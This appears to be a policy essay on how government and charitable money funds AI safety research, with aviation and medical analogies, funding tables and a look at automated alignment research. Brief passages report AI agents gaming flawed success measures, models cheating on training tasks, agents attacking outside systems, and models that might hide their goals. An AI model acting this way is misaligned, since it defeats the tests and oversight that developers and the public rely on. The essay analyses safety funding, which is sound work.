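Industry has been slow to adopt software verified to this standard, and no general rule required carmakers or aircraft makers to use it. The Chinese carmaker NIO later built an in-car operating system partly on seL4, but most manufacturers did not change their practice. In 2021 Australia's national science agency disbanded the seL4 team, which it had taken over, and a foundation with company members now looks after the code. DARPA has since paid for a further programme to make verification tools usable by ordinary engineers.

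An earlier attempt shows that publishing a security standard isn't enough if the government doesn't buy products that meet it. In 1983 the US Defense Department issued security criteria for computers, whose top grade required formal methods. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, worked on a system to meet that grade but cancelled it in 1990, late in development, because it expected too few sales. The government was the most obvious customer, but its agencies could still buy cheaper, less secure machines.

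Verified software could make it harder for an AI agent to access files it shouldn't. It can't yet prove that the agent has good intentions, because nobody knows how to define them precisely enough.

### Wind shear and a fuel that still burned

Aviation research shows what happens when a rule guarantees a market. Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, can drive an airliner into the runway when it occurs near the ground. According to the NASA fact sheet *Making the Skies Safe from Windshear*, it caused or contributed to 26 major American airline accidents between 1964 and 1985, in which 620 people died. The last of these, near Dallas in August 1985, killed 137.

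The following year NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a joint programme to detect wind shear ahead of an aircraft. Existing devices warned pilots only once the aircraft was in it. NASA fitted a Boeing 737 with radar and other sensors, flew it through storms, and showed that pilots could get 10 to 40 seconds' notice. Manufacturers developed their own radar sets alongside the research.

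The FAA had meanwhile ordered airlines in 1988 to install wind shear warning devices, and it gave a few of them extra time to wait for the forward-looking kind. Continental put the first such radar into service in late 1994. The rule ensured that airlines would buy a warning device, and the research made a better one available. Airlines already had good reason to avoid crashes, so they might have bought the radar anyway, but probably later.

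The number of lives the research saved is harder to estimate. American airlines had no fatal wind shear crash in the nine years between the one near Dallas and another at Charlotte in July 1994, but the new radar was not yet in service during that time. Better pilot training, sensors at airports and the older devices were presumably the main reasons. The radar may have prevented crashes since then, but no similar group of airlines flew without it for comparison.

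Another aviation programme, the FAA's work on a safer jet fuel, failed in public. The FAA spent years on an additive meant to stop kerosene from turning into a fine mist in a crash, because the mist burns fiercely. The additive did well in smaller tests, and the FAA hoped to require it. On 1 December 1984, the FAA and NASA used remote control to deliberately crash a Boeing 720 in the desert, with treated fuel in its tanks and no one aboard. The aircraft hit the ground at an unplanned angle, a metal post cut into an engine, and the fuel caught fire. The fire took more than an hour to put out, and the FAA dropped the idea.

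The additive never reached an airliner, but the money was not all wasted, because a full-scale test kept the FAA from imposing an expensive rule that might have protected nobody. Before requiring AI developers to adopt a safety method, governments would need to test it at full scale, under conditions its inventors did not choose.

### Successes with nothing to compare them to

Ginexi (2026) told Congress in *Written Testimony* that NIH-supported work contributed to 354 of the 356 new drugs that regulators approved between 2010 and 2019, and warned that cutting the funding would end the supply of new drugs. The count shows how widely companies use public science, but not how many of the drugs would have appeared without the funding, perhaps a few years later. Only two of the drugs were developed without NIH-supported work, which leaves almost nothing to compare the others with.

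Counts of patents have the same weakness. According to SSTI, which promotes regional innovation in the United States, 8.4% of the 365,380 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007 led directly to patents, and 30.8% produced research that private patents cited. But a company may cite a paper it could have done without. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller* describes a more demanding test, in which researchers use old review scores to identify the grants that a 40% smaller budget would have eliminated, then look for drugs linked to those grants. This test is at least based on a realistic cut, though another scientist might still have made the same discovery.

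Failures attract less attention, which makes the record look better than it is. Acemoglu cites studies finding that recent Chinese industrial policy did not make companies more productive, and that pressure from above distorted what Chinese academics studied. The convincing successes he cites came from support for broad sectors, such as heavy industry in South Korea. Even without political pressure, money often goes to the wrong people. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that dividing existing research money better would produce as much extra science as increasing budgets by about 40%.

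Bryan and Williams explain that it is very hard to establish how innovation would have gone under different incentives. NIH's cut-off happened to give economists a comparison, but a funder could create one deliberately by drawing lots among applications that reviewers rate about equally, then tracking those it doesn't fund as carefully as those it does.

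## Public and charitable funding of AI safety research

Studies of medicine and defence suggest that outside money can add to company research instead of replacing it. The effect is harder to judge in AI, because most of the money is recent and funders report it at different stages. A budget request may never become a grant, and a grant may take years to spend. For example, a charity that agrees to pay a research group $68 million over three years may count the full amount in the year it signs the agreement.

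### Government programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded research on hostile inputs, such as a sticker that makes an AI system mistake a tank for a school bus, through its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Companies did some of the work. Intel was the prime contractor on one four-year project, and DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists IBM and Google Research among the groups that produced free tools for testing defences.

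The US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million over two years on research into AI systems whose safety could be supported by proofs or rigorous tests. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excluded defences against attackers and projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. The charity Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to the programme. NSF has announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Two are mainly about generative AI, and most of the others concern robots, self-driving cars, power grids and other automated systems.

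The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical staff, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. The programme began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also partners. UK AISI had planned to take new applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

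Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme on mathematical proofs of safety with £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The first call for proposals offered £3.5 million for work on theory (ARIA, 2024). ARIA later cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research and a planned round of grants for uses such as energy networks. In May 2026 it refocused the programme on cybersecurity.

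The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mainly tests advanced models and works on standards. It also has a role in AI Forge, a research forum that DARPA and NSF planned to launch in summer 2026. Granted AI, which sells tools to grant applicants, expected AI Forge to offer universities about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year.

### Charities

Charities now promise much more than these government programmes do. The largest is Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed slightly more in August 2026 alone than in all of 2025. These totals include security work and recruiting people into the field, so not all of the money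 pays for research.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. The base grant alone is about three times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

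The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates what other charities will give. Its figures for all funders add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, although it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Many of the 2026 figures are guesses. For example, the figure for Longview Philanthropy, a charity adviser, is double its total for the first half of the year. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is $250 million.

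| Funder and programme | Promised, requested or expected | Committed or awarded | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, GARD | $10m requested for 2024, none for 2025 | – | Robustness to deceptive inputs |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m for 2023 and 2024 | $10.9m to 11 projects | Safety guarantees for robots, vehicles, power grids and some generative AI |
| UK AISI and partners, Alignment Project | £27m | 60 grants of £50,000 to £1m | Alignment theory, oversight and control |
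| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m, including an £18m award later cancelled | – | Mathematical proofs of safety, now mainly for cybersecurity |
| DARPA and NSF, AI Forge | About $750,000 to $3m a project | – | University research on AI |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn in 2026 | $168m in 2024, $351m in 2025 | Technical safety, security and building up the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350m in 2026 | About $60m in 2025 | AI safety |
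| OpenAI Foundation | About $250m in 2026 | None in 2025 | Model safety, cybersecurity, biosecurity and effects on young people |

None of these figures measures what researchers have actually spent. They also can't be reliably compared with company spending, because there is no sound estimate of what companies spend on safety research. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) puts the world total, including companies, at under $400 million a year. It starts with an earlier estimate of $176 million for charities, companies and universities, adds $100 million for government safety institutes, and allows a generous margin for error. But Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 would account for almost all of that $176 million, leaving next to nothing for every company and university. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of safety research, and charitable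 giving has grown so much since then that Fox's total is out of date.

Anthropic's figure for the share of its research computing that went to safety is more reliable. But it covers one week at one company and excludes salaries, so it can't be compared with a grant budget.

### Which gaps the money fills

Some of this money went to topics that companies had little commercial reason to study. When GARD began, few businesses were asking for help with hostile inputs. ARIA and the Alignment Project have also funded work that customers seem unlikely to pay extra for. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists highly abstract mathematics, such as ways to describe uncertain processes with diagrams. The Alignment Project gave a grant to economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

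Public and charitable funding also supports some work that companies might pay for. One Alignment Project grant went to Stanford researchers developing a more predictable way to train models. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI company would like to know. When the UK government launched the project, it argued that solving alignment would remove one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. If so, businesses should be willing to pay for some of this work.

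The largest research programmes give little funding to other topics that companies neglect. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the Alignment Project to security and safety risks from misaligned systems. A study of how patients act on a chatbot's medical advice would be unlikely to qualify. Strauss and colleagues found few papers on such topics from companies, and not many more from universities. Public and charitable funders have therefore done more to correct companies' possible bias against alignment work that customers can't see than to correct the neglect of what happens after a product's release.

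### Paying for what companies would have done

Some advisers to charities argue that charities should avoid funding safety research with commercial value. A company will pay to prevent failures as long as this saves it more than it costs. If a charity prevents some of those failures first, the company has less reason to act, just as downstream firms in Tsoy's model do less when the provider does more. On this view, charities should fund research with no commercial return, because no company would otherwise do it.

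The counterargument is that companies often fail to adopt a safeguard because developing it costs too much, and outside research can lower that cost. Suppose a safeguard is worth B to a company. Research on it costs R, and putting the result into products costs D. A company that cares only about profit will do both if

B > R + D

If a charity pays for the research and publishes the result, the company needs only B > D. The grant therefore changes the company's decision when B lies between D and R + D. If research costs $8 million and adoption costs $4 million, the possible outcomes are:

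| Value of the safeguard to the company | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| $15m | Pays for the research and adopts the safeguard | Adopts it and saves $8m |
| $10m | Does nothing | Adopts it |
| $2m | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Crowding out happens in the top row. The company saves $8 million, which it might spend on other safety work but might equally spend on making its models more capable. The middle row is a reason to fund research that is almost profitable, which charities would miss if they looked only for work with no commercial value.

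The bottom row shows a weakness in the advice to fund only unprofitable work. A company that would gain nothing from a safeguard may not use it, even when the research is free. Such research depends on a regulator requiring the safeguard, a court holding companies liable for leaving it out, or managers giving up some profit to use it. The research can also help by showing that a danger is larger than companies thought, which raises B.

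A charity can also insist that a safeguard be published for every company to use, whereas a company that develops one itself may keep it secret. In the example, a grant that merely saves a large company $8 million might still help a smaller rival for which the safeguard is worth only $10 million.

Some advocates of funding unprofitable research also worry that preventing minor accidents could weaken pressure for stronger safeguards, because visible failures make companies, voters and governments more careful. But minor accidents hurt people, and they aren't a reliable warning, since a model that hides its goals might cause a major accident first. The worry is therefore a better reason to fund research on hidden failures than to neglect research on visible ones.

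### Evidence on crowding out

ARIA's cancellation of an £18 million award is the clearest example of a funder acting on the crowding-out argument. The award would have paid a non-profit to develop AI that could use ARIA's mathematical tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive "by default". The decision fits ARIA's rule, which Ammann sets out in *Safeguarded AI*, that a programme should pursue something unlikely to happen without the agency.

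This shows that a funder expected companies to do the work, but not that companies would have done less if ARIA had gone ahead. Companies also had commercial reasons to want the abilities ARIA expected, such as writing mathematical proofs about software, so the case gives little guidance on research into hidden goals.

ARIA's new plan relies on commercial demand to encourage safer training. ARIA will release its tools for anyone to use, and Dalrymple expects leading AI companies to train models on them because they want difficult new tasks. Models can cheat less easily on a task that requires a proof than on one that requires passing a few tests. Companies might therefore adopt a safer kind of training because someone else had paid to develop it. Part of the attraction is that this training would also make their models better at reasoning.

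GARD gives some evidence that outside work reaches users. DARPA passed GARD tools to the Pentagon's AI office and released others to the public. But this doesn't show that the tools made anyone safer, and researchers could still break most published defences in 2025, years after GARD began. GARD's testing tools may prove more useful than its defences, since they make it easier to find out that a defence doesn't work.

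Research on controlling misaligned models is a more encouraging case. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it, but Coefficient Giving credits Redwood Research, a non-profit it funds, with pioneering the field. If so, charitable money supported a topic that the leading companies were barely publishing on. Coefficient Giving now plans to give Redwood more than $70 million over two years. This funding carries a greater risk of replacing money that companies would have spent anyway, because companies whose agents have attacked outside systems now have their own reasons to pay for control research.

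The studies of medical and defence research can't settle whether outside funding displaces companies' own research in AI, because a company could keep its research budget the same and still drop the topic that a charity had taken over. To detect this, researchers would need to know how many people and how much computing power each company assigns to a topic before and after a large outside grant, but companies rarely publish these figures.

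Funders could at least find out what their grants add. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. It could check how many of the 41 invited applicants it did not fund did the research anyway, perhaps with a company's money. Comparing applicants who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one would be fairer, though with so few projects it would detect only large effects.

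### Models, computing power and people

A grant also buys less research if the researcher can't access the system that needs studying. The Alignment Project offers credits for cloud computing and for using companies' models over the internet. Such credits usually let a researcher query a model, but not inspect its internal workings or see how the company trained it. MacDiarmid and colleagues could link cheating to wider misbehaviour because they worked with Anthropic's own training tasks, and an academic with credits could not have run the same experiment.

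Government institutes have better access to leading AI models than outside researchers do. UK AISI says it has priority access, and its alignment team can advise the researchers it funds, but that doesn't give them the same access. Records of how people use AI products are even harder to get, because companies have privacy and commercial reasons not to share them.

Computing power is becoming easier for safety researchers to get. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the chip maker has promised British safety researchers computing worth an average of $50 million a year for five years. They can't use this to pay salaries. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for work on open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can study. Resolution will buy enough computing for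 small and medium experiments but plans no large training runs. Outside researchers can therefore study many failures that appear in smaller models, but not those that appear only when a company trains a very large one.

Money doesn't quickly produce experienced staff. Resolution pays well above the norm for universities and non-profits but won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to raise salaries, and it wants more employees of AI companies to leave and start safety projects. If those employees already worked on safety and their employers don't replace them, funding their new projects moves research out of a company without adding any. The funding may still be worthwhile if it lets them study something their employer would not fund.

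Governments can lose people in the same way. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. The largest charitable grant for alignment therefore supports a leader who used to work at a public institute, and the institute's loss may offset part of what the grant achieves.

Charities also lack staff to award grants. Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for its AI teams, predicts that a new employee would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving has sped up by letting most grants proceed with approval from one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. This speed helps if time is short, but it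 leaves little time to check whether a company would have paid for the same work.

### Automated research

AI agents may ease the shortage of researchers, at least for problems with a clear measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten such problems, including deception and sycophancy in small open models. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, checked the scores and tried again. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

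An agent could score well by finding a trick that works on only one test, so Chen and colleagues checked the methods on a test the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

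The work can also be cheap. In an earlier trial, agents looked for a way to train a model without giving it the correct answers. After a combined 800 hours, they had closed 97% of the performance gap with a model trained on those answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that rate, $1 million would buy about 45,000 hours.

Choosing what to study is much harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' judgements 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so the best result was barely distinguishable from luck.

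The test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, so a low score doesn't prove that a model chose badly. But a second study also found a weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, asked them to propose new projects, and compared the proposals with real papers from 2026. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from a model rated the models' proposals lower, and the gap was largest for expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. A charity looking for neglected research therefore can't assume that an AI's unusual suggestion is a good idea others have missed.

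Agents can also exploit a flawed measure of success. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* notes that UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported agents taking extreme measures to improve a score. A funder that bought thousands of hours of automated research would still need people to check whether the results were real.

Cheap automated research gives public and charitable funders less reason to pay for measurable fixes to AI products. If a company can reduce sycophancy for a few thousand dollars, it doesn't need a grant to do so, and its own AI agents can work on models that outsiders can't access. Deciding which hidden failures matter and working out how to measure them still requires people, so grants for that work are less likely to fund something a company would have paid for anyway.

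Resolution expresses hope that automation will help with unprofitable research too. It argues that theory offers more ways to check an agent's work than experiments aimed at raising a score. For example, a computer can check every step of a proof even if no customer would pay for the theorem. Researchers would still have to show that the theorem's assumptions hold for real AI models, which a proof checker can't do.
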